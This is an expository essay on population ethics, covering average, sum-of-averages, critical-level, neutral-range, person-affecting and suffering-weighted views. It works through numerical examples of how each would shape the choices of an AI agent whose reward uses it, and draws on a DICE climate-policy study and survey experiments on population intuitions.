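A small population limits how bad a life an agent with an averaged reward would add to avoid adding more people with decent lives. If ten people are at 10, adding one person at −1,000 brings the average down to about −82, whereas adding people at 5 can't bring it below 5, so the agent would rather add any number of people at 5. The limit loosens as the population grows. Among a million people at 10, one newcomer at −1,000 lowers the average by about 0.001, and 203 newcomers at 5 lower it by slightly more, so the agent would choose one life of extreme misery over 203 decent ones.

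One problem with the average view is that it can count adding good lives as a loss. For the same reason, it rejects the first premise of Huemer's argument for the Repugnant Conclusion. Greaves calls the opposing claim, that adding people with lives worth living doesn't make things worse if everyone else's welfare stays the same, the Mere Addition Principle. She finds it puzzling at first sight that many philosophers are willing to give it up.

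### Grill's sum of averages

If the average covers everyone who has ever lived, the welfare of ancient Egyptians affects whether it is good to have a child today. Philosophers call this the Egyptology objection, and it is the same difficulty as the one about Euclid's welfare. Grill proposed a way out in 2023. Group people by when they were born, say by year, average the lifetime welfare of each group, and add up the averages:

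value = ū₁ + ū₂ + ū₃ + …

where ūₜ is the average for people born in period t, and a period without births counts as 0. A newcomer's welfare is then compared only with that of people born at about the same time. The sum also makes a long, prosperous future far better than an empty one, which a single average over everybody need not do.

Tarsney and colleagues answer that being born at the same time is no more relevant than being born in Egypt. A woman in ancient Mesoamerica could not have known about the Egyptians of her own day, but on Grill's view their prosperity could make it bad for her to have a child with a good life. If animals such as cicadas also count, parents would have a reason to avoid conceiving a well-off child in a year when a brood hatches, because the child would raise the average of a larger cohort by less.

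They consider another problem decisive. Three people will live whatever happens, and the only question is when one of them is born.

| Outcome | Born in period 1 | Born in period 2 | Sum of averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 and 31 | 11 | 26 + 11 = 37 |
| B | 30 | 10 and 20 | 30 + 15 = 45 |

In B, the person with a welfare of 21 is born later, and all three people are worse off by 1 point. But the average of each group rises, because the person who moves was below average in the first group and is above average in the second. Tarsney and colleagues call this the Okie paradox, after Will Rogers's joke that migrants from Oklahoma to California raised the average intelligence of both states. Total welfare and the average over all three people are both lower in B than in A.

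Grill could reply that future lives have value only collectively, and he says something close to this. Tarsney and colleagues think a birth cohort is not the kind of thing that has interests of its own. They also doubt that Grill's formula captures the idea, because it gives an unremarkable extra life positive value if that life's welfare is slightly above its cohort's average and negative value if it is slightly below.

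The paradox applies to an agent whose reward at each step is the mean welfare of the people alive. If each of the three people lives for one step, the agent's undiscounted return is 37 in A and 45 in B, so it chooses B, which delays a life and makes everyone worse off. Even when it doesn't change when anyone lives, the agent prefers to help people at times when few others are alive, because a point of welfare for one person adds 1/n to the reward when n people are alive.

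Averaging within groups in different places produces the same result. For example, a hospital might have two patients in ward 1, with welfare 8 and 6, and one patient in ward 2, with welfare 2. If the reward adds the two ward averages, moving the patient at 6 to ward 2 raises it from 7 + 2 = 9 to 8 + 4 = 12 without making anybody better off. The agent would still move the patient if doing so lowered each of the three patients' welfare by half a point.

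### People the agent cannot affect

A designer could avoid these tricks by using one average over everyone, including all the people and animals that the agent cannot affect. Tarsney and Thomas show what the average view then becomes. Suppose this background population has B members with an average welfare of c, and the agent's choice adds n individuals whose welfare sums to W. The overall average is

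(Bc + W)/(B + n) = c + (W − nc)/(B + n)

If B is very large, the denominator is almost the same for every option, so the option with the highest W − nc wins. W − nc is the sum of w − c over the individuals the choice concerns, so the average view becomes a critical-level view, with the critical level at the background's average welfare. If each person's life lasts one step, this is the summed reward with z = c, which a programmer also gets by subtracting the background mean from welfare data before adding it up.

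Even a small background population can change the agent's decision. Tarsney and Thomas give a formula for how large it must be, and in the four-resident example a few people are enough. Suppose the residents have neighbours at welfare 1 whom the agent can't affect. With seven neighbours, Add and Improve tie at an average of 3. With eight, Add scores 2.85, Improve 2.83, End 2.73 and Keep 2.67, so the agent that killed the worst-off resident when it counted only the four now creates a fifth. If a large background had an average of 5 instead, the agent would choose End. A designer who uses averaging therefore leaves z to be determined by who else exists and by whoever decides which of them to count.

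The real background population is enormous. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, compared with fewer than 10¹⁰ humans alive today. Counting all vertebrates over 500 million years gives 5 × 10²⁰. We can only guess their average welfare, but it is probably close to zero and may be slightly negative, because most were small animals that died young. If it is slightly negative, the average view is in practice close to the total view with a critical level a little below zero, and an agent that followed it would count adding some slightly bad lives as an improvement. If the universe contains large alien civilisations, the background average could be almost anything.

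Counting a background population in the average affects decisions about whether humanity survives. Tarsney and Thomas imagine ten billion people at welfare 1 and a choice between raising them all to 2 and creating further people at 1.5. If nobody else is counted, raising them gives the higher average however many people could be created, because creating people at 1.5 can't bring the average to 2. If a much larger background population at welfare 0 is also counted, creating more than about 6.7 billion people gives the higher average.

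A defender of averaging could try to reduce the size of the background population by giving simple animals less weight. But even if each past mammal is weighted by its lifespan and assigned only a mouse's number of cortical neurons, the weighted total is about 10¹³, a thousand times the present human population. The defender could instead average only over individuals the agent can still affect, which leaves out the past. Tarsney and Thomas object that agents who follow this rule can work against each other, as in the following case.

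- Agent A first chooses between creating one person at 0, who dies before agent B chooses, and creating one person at −1, who lives later.
- Agent B then chooses between creating three people at 5 and creating one person at 6.
- If A created the person at 0, B ignores that life as past and picks the single person at 6, since 6 is higher than 5.
- If A created the person at −1, B has to include that life. It picks the three people at 5, for an average of 3.5 instead of 2.5.

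From A's position, the average is 3 if B picks the single person and 3.5 if B picks the three, so A creates the miserable life to influence B. Both agents would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three people at 5. The same could happen between one agent's earlier and later decisions. A sum of momentary averages avoids this problem because past steps only add a constant to the return, but it keeps the incentives to kill and to reshuffle.

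### A climate model with both objectives

Climate economists have compared total and average objectives in a working model. Scovronick, Budolfson and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of population growth and population ethics on climate change mitigation policy*, used DICE, a model of the world economy and climate that searches for the carbon prices that maximise a measure of welfare over time. With a discount rate of ρ, the two measures were

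total: Σₜ nₜ × u(cₜ)/(1 + ρ)ᵗ

average: Σₜ u(cₜ)/(1 + ρ)ᵗ

where nₜ is the population in period t and u(cₜ) is the welfare of someone with average consumption. Their average objective is therefore a discounted sum of momentary averages, the same quantity that an agent maximises when its reward at each step is a mean.

Under the total objective, the model's best carbon price in 2025 was 85 per cent higher with the United Nations' high population projection than with the low one. Under the average objective, it was 5 per cent higher. The objectives differ even though the population is an input to each run, because the population changes size over time. The total gives a period with twice as many people twice the weight, while the sum of averages gives every period the same weight before discounting. Under the total objective, population growth therefore works like a lower discount rate. If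 the population grows by 1 per cent per step and γ is 0.99, a summed reward weights each step's average as if γ were 1.01 × 0.99, or 0.9999.

The two objectives also ranked the population projections in opposite orders. With the value of the UN's medium projection set at 100, the high projection scored 192.3 and the low one 40.4 under the total objective. Under the average objective, they scored 99.5 and 100.6. An agent that could choose the population as well as the carbon price would choose many more people under the total objective and slightly fewer under the average objective.

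The percentages depend on the model's zero point, which nobody had chosen with population in mind. In their supplement, Scovronick and colleagues calculate that the default welfare function puts the zero at an income of $3,775 a year. If the zero is at no income, the total objective gives 133.6 and 77.7 instead of 192.3 and 40.4. The high and low projections tie only when the zero rises to $43,915, about the average income in Britain at the time. Moving the zero doesn't change the best carbon prices, because each run takes the population as given. It also doesn't change how the average objective ranks the projections, because every projection has people in every period.

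Maximising average welfare only slightly favours a smaller population, and that result depends on how the model relates workers to output. In DICE, doubling the number of workers with the same capital and technology raises output by only about 62 per cent, so output per head falls by almost a fifth. When Spears, Kuruc and colleagues later added economic benefits of a larger population to the model, they found that a larger population raises average living standards for future generations, even after climate damage. An agent that maximises the average would then have a reason to favour more people too.

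The choice of objective may also matter less for climate policy than one might infer from these numbers. In *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?*, Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2021) quote the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's claim that the choice between total and average wellbeing "will make a great difference", and aim to show that such claims are exaggerated. One practical limit is that population size responds slowly even to very rapid changes in birth rates. For this reason, Spears and Budolfson concluded from a review of the demographic evidence that fertility policy is unlikely to have a large effect on carbon emissions.

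## Critical levels, neutral ranges and counting only existing people

A reward that adds up welfare gives the agent a reason to create anyone whose life would be above zero, and a reward that averages welfare gives it a reason to remove anyone below the mean. A designer who wants the agent to protect existing lives, without treating every possible new life as a gain, could set a separate standard for new lives. The critical-level view, which Blackorby and Donaldson proposed in 1984 and later developed with Bossert, does this by subtracting a fixed charge, κ (kappa), once for each life:

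value = Σᵢ (Uᵢ − κ)

Here Uᵢ is person i's lifetime welfare, the sum of w − z over the steps of their life. The outer sum covers everyone who ever lives. A new life raises the value if its lifetime welfare is above κ, so κ is the critical level. With κ = 0, the formula is the total view.

### Charging per life or per step

Raising z, by contrast, subtracts from the total for every time step a person lives. Suppose people have a welfare of 5 a year and z is 0. One life of 80 years and two lives of 40 years then both total 400. Subtracting κ = 100 per life reduces these totals to 300 and 200. Raising z to 1.25 instead subtracts 100 from the long life and 50 from each short one, so both options total 300.

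| Charge | One life of 80 years | Two lives of 40 years | One more year at welfare 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 400 | +1 |
| κ = 100 per life | 300 | 200 | +1 |
| z = 1.25 per year | 300 | 300 | −0.25 |

An agent with the per-life charge prefers longer lives to more lives, and it still counts another year at welfare 1 as worth having. An agent with the higher z would end a life that had only such years left.

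A designer can build κ into a reward by subtracting it once at each birth and not adding it back at death. The agent then creates a life if the discounted sum of w − z over that life is above κ, but prolongs a life if the sum over the remaining steps is above 0. If the designer instead subtracts κ at every step for everyone alive, the reward is the ordinary sum with z raised by κ, and the agent can stop the subtraction for a person by ending that person's life.

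*Population Ethics and the Value of Life* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 2005) stresses that ending a life can make things worse even if creating it also made things worse, because critics often miss this point. Suppose the critical level is 2 and two people have lifetime welfare of 4 and 1. The value is (4 − 2) + (1 − 2) = 1. Killing the second person early, so that their lifetime welfare is 0, would lower the value to 0. But if only the first person exists, the value is 2, and creating the second lowers it to 1. With a critical level of zero, killing the second person would still lower the value, but creating them would raise it from 4 to 5.

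In the four-resident example with z = 0, Add scores 29 − κ, Improve 26, Keep 24 and End 22. These scores leave out the charge for the four residents, which is the same under every option. If κ is above 3, the agent helps the resident at 2. No value of κ leads it to kill anyone, whereas raising z above 4 made it choose End.

Replacement now carries a penalty too. Suppose the agent could end a life after 40 years and start another of 40 years in its place. If both people live at 5 points a year, replacement lowers the agent's reward by 100, so the newcomer has to be more than 2.5 points a year better off to make up for it. With a newcomer at 8, the reward is 200 + 320 − 200 = 320, compared with 300 for leaving the first person alone.

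Discounting changes the effect of a given κ, because the charge comes at birth and the welfare comes later. With a yearly discount factor of 0.99, an 80-year life at welfare 5 per year is worth about 276 at birth instead of 400. If the charge were 300, an agent that discounts at this rate would not create that life, but an agent that doesn't discount would.

For digital minds, the designer also has to specify when a new life begins. If a program counts as one continuing life whatever happens to its memory, an agent could avoid the penalty for creating a new life by overwriting an old mind with a new one.

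### How high should the charge be?

Blackorby and colleagues support the view with a theorem. It applies to any ranking of populations that treats everyone alike, rates a population higher when somebody gains and nobody loses, has no sudden jumps, does not depend on people whom a choice doesn't affect, and has at least one critical level somewhere. If such a ranking also avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, it must be a critical-level view with a positive critical level, although it may first transform welfare so that gains to the worst off count for more. Adding a life that is worth living but falls below that level therefore makes the world worse. Blackorby and colleagues accept this because they think people who never exist have no interests, so nobody loses when such a life does not begin.

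A critical level has a worse effect when every available option adds people. Let the critical level κ be 5, on a scale of lifetime welfare. Adding ten people at 4 scores 10 × (4 − 5) = −10, and adding one person at −4 scores −4 − 5 = −9. The agent therefore prefers to create the one person whose life is bad for them. This is the Sadistic Conclusion, which averaging also faces. However bad that one life is, the agent prefers it to a large enough number of lives at 4. For example, one life at −1,000 scores −1,005, so the agent would choose it over 1,006 lives at 4, which score −1,006.

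A lower κ eases this problem but brings the view closer to the Repugnant Conclusion. Bykvist (2007), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ethically Neutral*, raises this dilemma for Broome, who defended a positive critical level in *Weighing Lives*. With κ = 5, ten billion people at 100 score 950 billion, and more than 95 trillion people at 5.01 score higher. Preferring the larger population is tolerable if a life at 5.01 is fairly good, but then the agent will sometimes choose misery over a large number of lives that are almost as good. If a life at 5.01 is mediocre, that choice is easier to excuse, but the preference for the larger population is harder to accept. Broome responds that the critical level is vague, so there is no fact about exactly where it lies.

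Bykvist argues that Broome should have set the critical level at zero and accepted the Repugnant Conclusion, and he finds Broome's two reasons for a positive level weak. One reason is that a life with zero welfare throughout seems as bad as a lifelong coma, so it would be better if it never started. But by definition, such a life isn't bad for the person. If it is bad instead because it is meaningless, the welfare numbers don't capture that, since a busy life in which effort and success exactly cancel out also scores zero at every moment.

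Broome's other reason is that we value long lives. Four periods at welfare 1 have a value of 4 − κ if one person lives them all, and 4 − 2κ if two people share them. Broome connects this with a couple who can save their child or have a new baby. Bykvist replies that our reaction to the couple's choice depends on there being an existing child who would lose out, while the formula gives the same ranking even before anyone has been conceived. Parents also have special duties to their existing children.

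He adds that κ would have to be very high to give the right answer, and the numbers above support this. Suppose the existing child has 40 more years at 5 and a new baby would have 80 years at 5. With κ = 100, the agent compares 200 for saving the child with 400 − 100 = 300 for creating the baby, and lets the child die. Only a κ above 200 prevents this, and then a new life of 40 years at 5 counts as a loss.

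### Creating people as neutral

Broome had earlier rejected critical levels because they conflict with a common intuition. *The Welfare Economics of Population* (Broome 1996) describes a couple who decide, for some trivial reason, not to have a child. The child would have had a good life, and the couple would have neither gained nor lost. Few people think the couple have done anything wrong. Broome suggests that economists share this intuition, since when they value life-saving they almost never count the children a rescued young person will go on to have. The intuition has a limit, since most people think it wrong to create somebody whose life would be full of pain.

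A single critical level can't express this. Suppose the couple could have a child at welfare level 2, have the same child at level 1, or have no child, and that nobody else is affected. If creating the child is neutral because it leaves the world exactly as good, then both outcomes with the child are exactly as good as no child, and so as each other. But the child is better off at 2, so that outcome is better. Adding a person can therefore leave the world equally good at no more than one welfare level. Above that level, existing people ought to make some sacrifice to create the person, and below it they ought to make some sacrifice to prevent a life that may be pleasant.

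Broome therefore turned to a range of critical levels, an idea that Parfit had suggested and Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson had worked out. One population is better than another only if it scores higher at every level in the range. If it scores higher at some levels and lower at others, neither population is better, and they aren't equally good either. Philosophers call such options incommensurable. Thornley's *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* compares a population of one person at 5 with a population of three people at 2. The scores are 5 and 6 at a critical level of 0, and 1 and −6 at a level of 4, so the view doesn't rank the two populations if the range includes both levels. The view can also rank having the child at 2 above having the child at 1 without ranking either against having no child.

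In *The structure of critical sets*, Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025) show why the neutral welfare levels must form an unbroken range. If adding someone at level 1 and adding someone at level 3 are both neutral, adding someone at level 2 must be neutral too. If adding someone at 2 were an improvement, adding someone at 3 would also be an improvement, and if adding someone at 2 made things worse, so would adding someone at 1.

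They also correct a mistake in earlier work, which had treated two definitions of the theory as the same. If the range runs from 0 to 2 inclusive, a newcomer at exactly 2 contributes 2 − c at each critical level c, which is positive at every level below 2 and zero at 2. A rule that requires at least as high a score at every level counts the addition as an improvement, while a rule that requires a higher score at every level does not rank it. The two rules agree if the range excludes its endpoints, the version Bossert and colleagues find most appealing. They reason that if adding somebody at one level has neither positive nor negative value, the same should be true at levels very close to it. A programmer has to choose between the two rules, though few lives will fall exactly on an endpoint when welfare is a sum over decades.

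### Can neutral additions cancel real losses?

Broome found a problem with neutral ranges. If the range runs from zero upwards without limit, adding a person at 3 is neutral and adding a person at −1 is bad, so adding both should be bad. But when both are added to a population of two people at 1, the view doesn't rank the larger population below the original. Broome concedes that the intuition itself may be at fault. Adding two people at 1 would bring the same total welfare as adding people at 3 and −1, yet the intuition implies that adding the first pair is neutral and adding the second is bad.

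Adding people can also cancel out losses to existing people. *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality* (Rabinowicz 2009) gives an example in which Adam has a welfare of 30 and Eve has 40. A change reduces both to 3 and adds a hundred people at 3. At a critical level of 1, the original population scores 68 and the new one 204. At a critical level of 3, they score 64 and 0. If both levels are in the neutral range, the change does not make the world worse, even though Adam and Eve lose 64 points between them. An agent instructed only to avoid making the world worse could impose that loss if it also created the hundred people. In *Weighing Lives*, Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy". He finds it incredible that global warming might not count as bad overall merely because it also changes who comes to exist.

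Rabinowicz answers that the objection uses "neutral" in two senses. Adding a person is neutral if, by itself, it makes the world neither better nor worse. It doesn't follow that the addition counts for nothing when something else also changes. He adds that Broome's own view, with one vague critical level, has much the same result, since it leaves indeterminate whether the loss to Adam and Eve is outweighed. Both replies seem right, but they are little help to someone who liked the intuition because it seemed to let us ignore changes in population.

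Rabinowicz also explains the incommensurability in terms of permissible preferences. On his account, one option is better than another if everybody ought to prefer it, and two options are "on a par" if it is permissible to prefer either. One person may welcome new lives with welfare above 1 and another only those above 3, and both preferences can be reasonable. Rabinowicz thinks Broome's vague level is too dogmatic because it implies that only one ranking is correct, even if it is indeterminate which.

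He ends by proposing a view that avoids the Sadistic Conclusion. Perhaps some range of lives is neither better nor worse than non-existence for the people who live them, and adding a person is neutral only in that range. Adding a life would then improve the world if the life is good for the person who lives it, and make the world worse if it is bad for them. The Repugnant Conclusion still technically follows, but if the range is wide, the lives in the huge population are well above any life that is bad to live.

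Thornley thinks that a fixed critical level and a range both have problems. Suppose κ = 5, a long and eventful life has welfare 5.01, and an identical life with a little more pain, say from a hangnail, has welfare 4.99. One life without the hangnail is better than any number of lives with it, because its score is positive and theirs are negative. Enough lives at 5.01 are also better than any population of wonderful lives, and enough lives at 4.99 are worse than any population of awful ones. If an agent can create millions of similar minds, a tiny error in estimating their welfare could determine whether it creates all of them or none.

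A range softens this discontinuity but lets neutral lives cancel more of the good in other lives. Suppose the range runs from −1 to 4, so that it includes a blank life at 0, with nothing good or bad in it. At a critical level of 4, ten people at 100 score 960 and ten people at −100 score −1,040. Each blank life added to the happy group lowers its score by 4. With 501 blank lives, the happy group scores −1,044 and is no longer better than the miserable one. Thornley argues that moving the range doesn't help, because some other trivial life would then cancel the good, such as a life with a second of happiness and no pain.

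Thornley also notes that critical ranges make no difference when populations are the same size, because the critical level cancels out. A range therefore can't explain why a turbulent life and a drab one might be impossible to rank. He instead places the imprecision in the trade-offs between goods and bads. A child may be unable to say whether a bowl of jelly is worth eating a hundred peas, and removing one pea may not settle the matter. In a reward, this would mean replacing the single number w with separate measures of, say, happiness and suffering, and allowing a range of exchange rates between them. Thornley claims that his view avoids all forms of the Sadistic Conclusion and the worst cases of greediness.

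### Counting only people who already exist

A designer could try to express neutrality more directly by leaving possible people out of the reward. Philosophers call such views person-affecting, because they imply that an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody. Broome traces the main argument to the philosopher Jan Narveson, who held that we owe it to people to promote their welfare, and that we can't fail someone by not creating them.

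In the four-resident example, such an agent has no reason to choose Add, so it picks Improve. But it also ignores harm to anyone it creates. Suppose creating a hundred workers who would live at −5 would raise each resident's welfare by 1. The reward would rise by 4, while total welfare with z = 0 would fall by 496. The designer could address this by counting new people only when their lives are bad. But then a thousand newcomers, 999 living at 8 and one at −1, would count as a loss of 1, and the agent would avoid creating any of them.

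This view is also hard to write as an ordinary return. If the reward at each step covers everyone alive at that step, a newborn's welfare enters the return from birth, and the agent has the same incentives as under the total view. To avoid this, the designer has to give the agent a list of people who count. If the list never changes, everyone on it will eventually die, leaving the agent with nobody to serve. If the designer updates the list as people are born, the agent's preferences change with each birth.

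Broome has an example of such a change. Two parents with one child are deciding whether to have a second.

| Option | Parents | First child | Second child | Total for the existing three | Total for all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 and 4 | 6 | 1 | 14 | 15 |
| B | 4 and 4 | 5 | Never exists | 13 | 13 |
| C | 4 and 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 16 |

Before the second child exists, an agent that counts only the three existing people prefers A to C. After the birth, it counts all four and prefers C to A. If it could bind its later choices, it would do so before the birth, such as by putting the family's money in a trust for the first child. If it couldn't, it would foresee that it would choose C after the birth, which is worse than B for the existing three, so it would prevent the birth.

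The economist Partha Dasgupta proposed a procedure that reaches the same answer, B. It first picks the best option for each possible population, which eliminates A, and then lets the existing people choose among the remaining options, giving less weight to outsiders. Broome objects that the result depends on who the second child would be. If A would produce a different child from C, nothing eliminates A, and the procedure recommends it. He also doubts the rationale, because a possible child has no claim to exist at all, rather than the weaker claim of an outsider.

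Vallentyne's *Broome on Moral Goodness and Population Ethics* defends the person-affecting approach as a view about which acts are permissible. On this view, an act is wrong only if it wrongs somebody, and people who never exist can't be wronged. He compares three people at welfare 5 with only two of those people at 6. A critical-level view with the level set at 2 favours the three people, by 9 to 8. He thinks the two who will exist anyway should have priority. But if the choice is between one person at 4 and five entirely different people at 1, he permits either, since nobody in either outcome could have been better off. An agent under these rules could choose a policy that leaves future people with welfare barely above zero, as long as a better policy would have led to different people being born.

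A designer might do this unintentionally. Eckersley remarks that methods which learn an AI system's objective from people's behaviour, such as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, may already commit it to a person-affecting view, because they pool the preferences of people who exist now. He warns that this could lead to a "dictatorship of the present", in which the welfare of later generations can't change the ranking. He raises this as a philosophical concern and doesn't test it. Later generations' welfare may still have some influence, because people alive today care about their grandchildren and some care about strangers in the distant future. But it would affect the agent's choices only to the extent that somebody alive today cares about it.

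## Giving suffering more weight than happiness

A designer who counts new people only when their lives are bad treats suffering and happiness unequally. Philosophers have proposed several asymmetries of this kind, and an agent's choices depend on which one its reward contains:

- Only suffering counts. A time step at welfare w contributes w − z if that number is negative, and 0 otherwise.
- Suffering counts λ (lambda) times as much as happiness of the same size. A step contributes w − z if that number is positive, and λ(w − z) if it is negative.
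- Some suffering is so bad that no amount of happiness can outweigh it, although happiness can outweigh milder suffering.
- There is a reason not to create people whose lives would be miserable, but no reason to create people whose lives would be happy.

Strong negative utilitarianism holds that only suffering matters, while weak negative utilitarianism also counts happiness but gives suffering more weight. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* disputes the claim that no philosophers support these views. Its examples include Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist, who described themselves as "members of the negative utilitarian family", and Clark Wolf, who defends a negative critical-level view.

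### How a weight moves the threshold for a good life

Suppose a life alternates between steps 1 point above zero and steps 1 point below, and that a share p of the steps are bad. The average contribution per step is

(1 − p) − λp

which is positive only if p is below 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, the life is net positive if less than 50 per cent of it is bad. The limit falls to 25 per cent with λ = 3 and to 10 per cent with λ = 9. If the good steps are h points above zero and the bad ones s points below, the limit is h/(h + λs), so with λ = 3 and bad steps twice as intense as good ones, it is about 14 per cent.

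The weight on suffering, λ, also affects whether the agent prolongs lives. For the patient with ten weeks at 3 points below zero and then twenty weeks at 2 points above, the remaining weeks are worth 40 − 30λ without discounting, which is negative for any λ above 4/3. Even a weight of 1.5 would therefore lead the agent to end the patient's life.

The designer also has to decide whether λ, the weight on suffering, applies to steps or to whole lives. Suppose a life has 60 steps with welfare +1 and 40 with welfare −1. If λ = 3 applies to each bad step, the total is 60 − 120 = −60, and the agent prevents the life. If λ applies only to lives with a negative total, this life keeps its unweighted total of +20, and the agent creates it.

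Giving extra weight to welfare below zero also makes the zero point matter in a fixed population. Suppose the agent can raise the resident at 2 by 2 points or the resident at 6 by 3 points. Without the weight, the second option adds more to the sum wherever the designer puts the zero point, z. If welfare below z counts three times as much (λ = 3) and z = 5, helping the resident at 2 adds 6 to the sum, while helping the resident at 6 adds 3. If z = 0, neither resident is below zero, so the weight has no effect and the second option still adds more.

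In the four-resident example, giving suffering more weight can lead the agent to help the worst-off resident. With an unweighted sum, the agent chooses Improve only if z is between 3 and 4. A weight of λ on suffering lowers the start of that range to 2 + 1/λ, which is about 2.33 for λ = 3. The range still ends at 4, above which the agent chooses End.

The number of actual lives below the threshold depends on how bad people's lives are. *The world destruction argument* (Knutsson, 2019) cites the philosopher David Benatar, who argues that human life is far worse than most people think. He points to how much of it is unpleasant experience and frustrated desire, and he thinks biases make people's assessments of their own lives unreliable. If he is right, even a small λ could make many ordinary lives count as losses. But a designer who distrusts those assessments also loses much of the evidence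 for where zero lies.

The uncertainty is even greater for animals. Knutsson reports that, on a scale from −10 to 10, the agricultural economist F. Bailey Norwood gave chickens raised for meat a 3, while the animal welfare expert Sara Shields gave them −8. With λ = 3, those ratings become 3 and −24. An agent managing the U.S. industry, which raised nearly nine billion such chickens in 2007, would make opposite decisions depending on which expert it relied on.

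### What people say about the weight

In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) report nine experiments with 5,776 participants, all recruited online in the United States. In one, participants imagined a world of 1,000 people. Some were always extremely happy, as if falling in love, and the rest were always extremely unhappy, as if under torture. On average, participants said that about 76 per cent would have to be happy for it to be better for the world to exist than not. Another group judged lives that mixed the two experiences, and said that 75 per cent of the time would have to be happy. These answers imply a λ of about 3.

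But torture may be more intense than falling in love. In a later experiment, the researchers described mild happiness and unhappiness and told participants that the two were exactly equal in intensity, so that the imagined people themselves would regard an hour of each as neutral overall. The averages fell to 62 per cent of people and 60 per cent of the time, so λ was about 1.5. The most common answer was 51 per cent, and 37 per cent of participants answered 50 or 51. Many participants therefore gave suffering no extra weight, and the other participants' answers raised the average to 1.5.

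No single λ fits all the answers. Caviola and colleagues also varied the intensities, using a scale from −100 to 100 on which 1 stood for very mild happiness. Participants wanted 62 per cent of people to be happy when the happiness was extreme and the unhappiness mild, and 82 per cent when the happiness was mild and the unhappiness extreme. If "mild" means 1 and "extreme" means 100, someone who weighted happiness and unhappiness equally would have answered about 1 per cent and 99 per cent. To match the actual answers, λ would have to be about 160 in the first case and 0.05 in the second. Participants took intensity into account, but their answers changed much less than they would have if they had multiplied by it.

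Caviola and colleagues suggest that evolution may explain part of the asymmetry, since failing to avoid a danger can kill you and missing a pleasure rarely does. That could make the worst suffering more intense than the greatest happiness. If a welfare scale already measures this difference in intensity, a designer who sets λ = 3 based on the comparison with torture would count the difference twice.

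The other experiments compared average and total welfare. When everyone was equally well off, participants preferred larger happy populations and smaller unhappy ones, which a concern for average welfare alone can't explain. But they preferred one billion happy people to ten billion. When total welfare was the same, they preferred 4,000 people with a welfare of 60 each to 6,000 with 40 each, although only about a third or fewer could work out the totals.

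When average and total welfare favored different populations, participants' answers fell between the two. They preferred 100,000 people at 90 to 1,000 people at 100, and were about evenly balanced when the larger group was at 70. When the larger group was at 50, they preferred the 1,000 people. For happy populations, this held even when the larger group had a billion members.

Participants tended to prefer 1,000 people at −100 plus another 1,000 at −90 to the first thousand alone. The additions raise the average to −95 but nearly double the total suffering. When Caviola and colleagues asked people to reflect before answering, their answers moved closer to what total welfare would favour, but not enough to reverse this result. Yet when asked in the abstract whether it was good to add unhappy people who were less unhappy than average, participants said it was bad. Caviola and colleagues warn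 against drawing moral conclusions directly from such intuitions. A designer who copied these intuitions into a reward could give the agent a reason to create a thousand people in near-maximal misery.

### When no amount of happiness is enough

*The weight of suffering* (Mogensen, 2022) derives the seemingly extreme claim that some suffering outweighs any happiness from two premises that many people would accept. Here, a "lousy" life is one that is only just not worth living.

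- Some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, would be worse than any number of lousy lives.
- Enough lousy lives can outweigh any number of good lives, however good they are.

He also assumes that we can compare any two populations, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to the ranking.

Suppose one tortured life were no worse than some number k of lousy lives. Then two tortured lives would be no worse than 2k lousy lives, and ten billion would be no worse than ten billion times k. That contradicts the premise about torture, so one tortured life must be worse than any number of lousy ones. Take any number of happy lives. By the other premise, enough lousy lives would outweigh them. One tortured life is worse than those lousy lives, so it outweighs the happy lives too.

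Mogensen doesn't claim that we should accept this conclusion. We can avoid it by accepting the total view, on which the premise about torture is false because enough lousy lives have a lower total than ten billion tortured ones. We can also avoid it by holding that some lives may be so good that they justify any number of lousy ones. Mogensen also doubts a popular argument for the conclusion, based on Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child. Readers sympathise with the citizens who walk away. But he finds that his own reaction changes if the child lives in a distant country and her suffering isn't what makes the city happy. He thinks readers object to using the child rather than to the balance of happiness and suffering.

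An agent that followed this view strictly would compare options first by the chance of a tortured life. Two options almost never have exactly the same chance, so happiness would almost never affect the decision. The agent would give up a paradise to make one tortured life less likely by one in a trillion. If a programmer instead used a very large weight, subtracting a billion points for each tortured life, then a billion and one lives at 1 point above zero would outweigh one tortured life.

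The view also seems to favour extinction, since a long future will probably contain at least one tortured life. Mogensen answers that the threshold may be so terrible that no life will ever reach it, and that a ranking of outcomes doesn't by itself determine what anyone should do. The second answer doesn't work for an agent whose reward is the ranking, because it acts only on that ranking.

### Creating miserable and happy people

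Jan Narveson summed up the intuition about procreation in 1973: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." The view becomes asymmetric once it also counts creating miserable people as bad.

*Minimalist views of wellbeing* (Ajantaival, 2023) summarises an explanation from the philosopher Johann Frick. Frick thinks our reasons are conditional on people existing. We should satisfy the interests of those who exist, but we have no reason to create interests in order to satisfy them. On this view, we have a reason to make an existing person happier but not to create a happy person, even though both would increase total wellbeing. We also have a reason not to create a miserable life, because it would violate the interests of whoever lived it.

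Peter Singer once argued similarly that creating an unsatisfied preference puts a debit in a moral ledger, and that satisfying the preference only cancels the debit.

Participants in two of Caviola and colleagues' experiments didn't share this asymmetry. On a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 for "equally good", they gave an average of 5.06 to adding one extremely happy person to a world of neutral people and 3.08 to adding one extremely unhappy person, which are about equally far from 4. This doesn't refute Frick, because participants rated how good the resulting world would be, while his claim is about reasons to act. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people may consider it wrong to create a miserable person but merely optional to create a happy one.

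Uncertainty makes the asymmetry hard to put into a reward. Suppose a child has a 95 per cent chance of a life worth 100 and a 5 per cent chance of a life worth −10. If the designer counts good lives as 0 before taking the expectation, the birth is worth −0.5 and the agent prevents it. If the designer takes the expectation first, which gives 94.5, and then counts positive values as 0, the birth is neutral. An ordinary return works the first way, because it averages the rewards the agent receives. Since every birth carries some risk of a bad life, the agent would prevent all births unless existing people gained enough from them.

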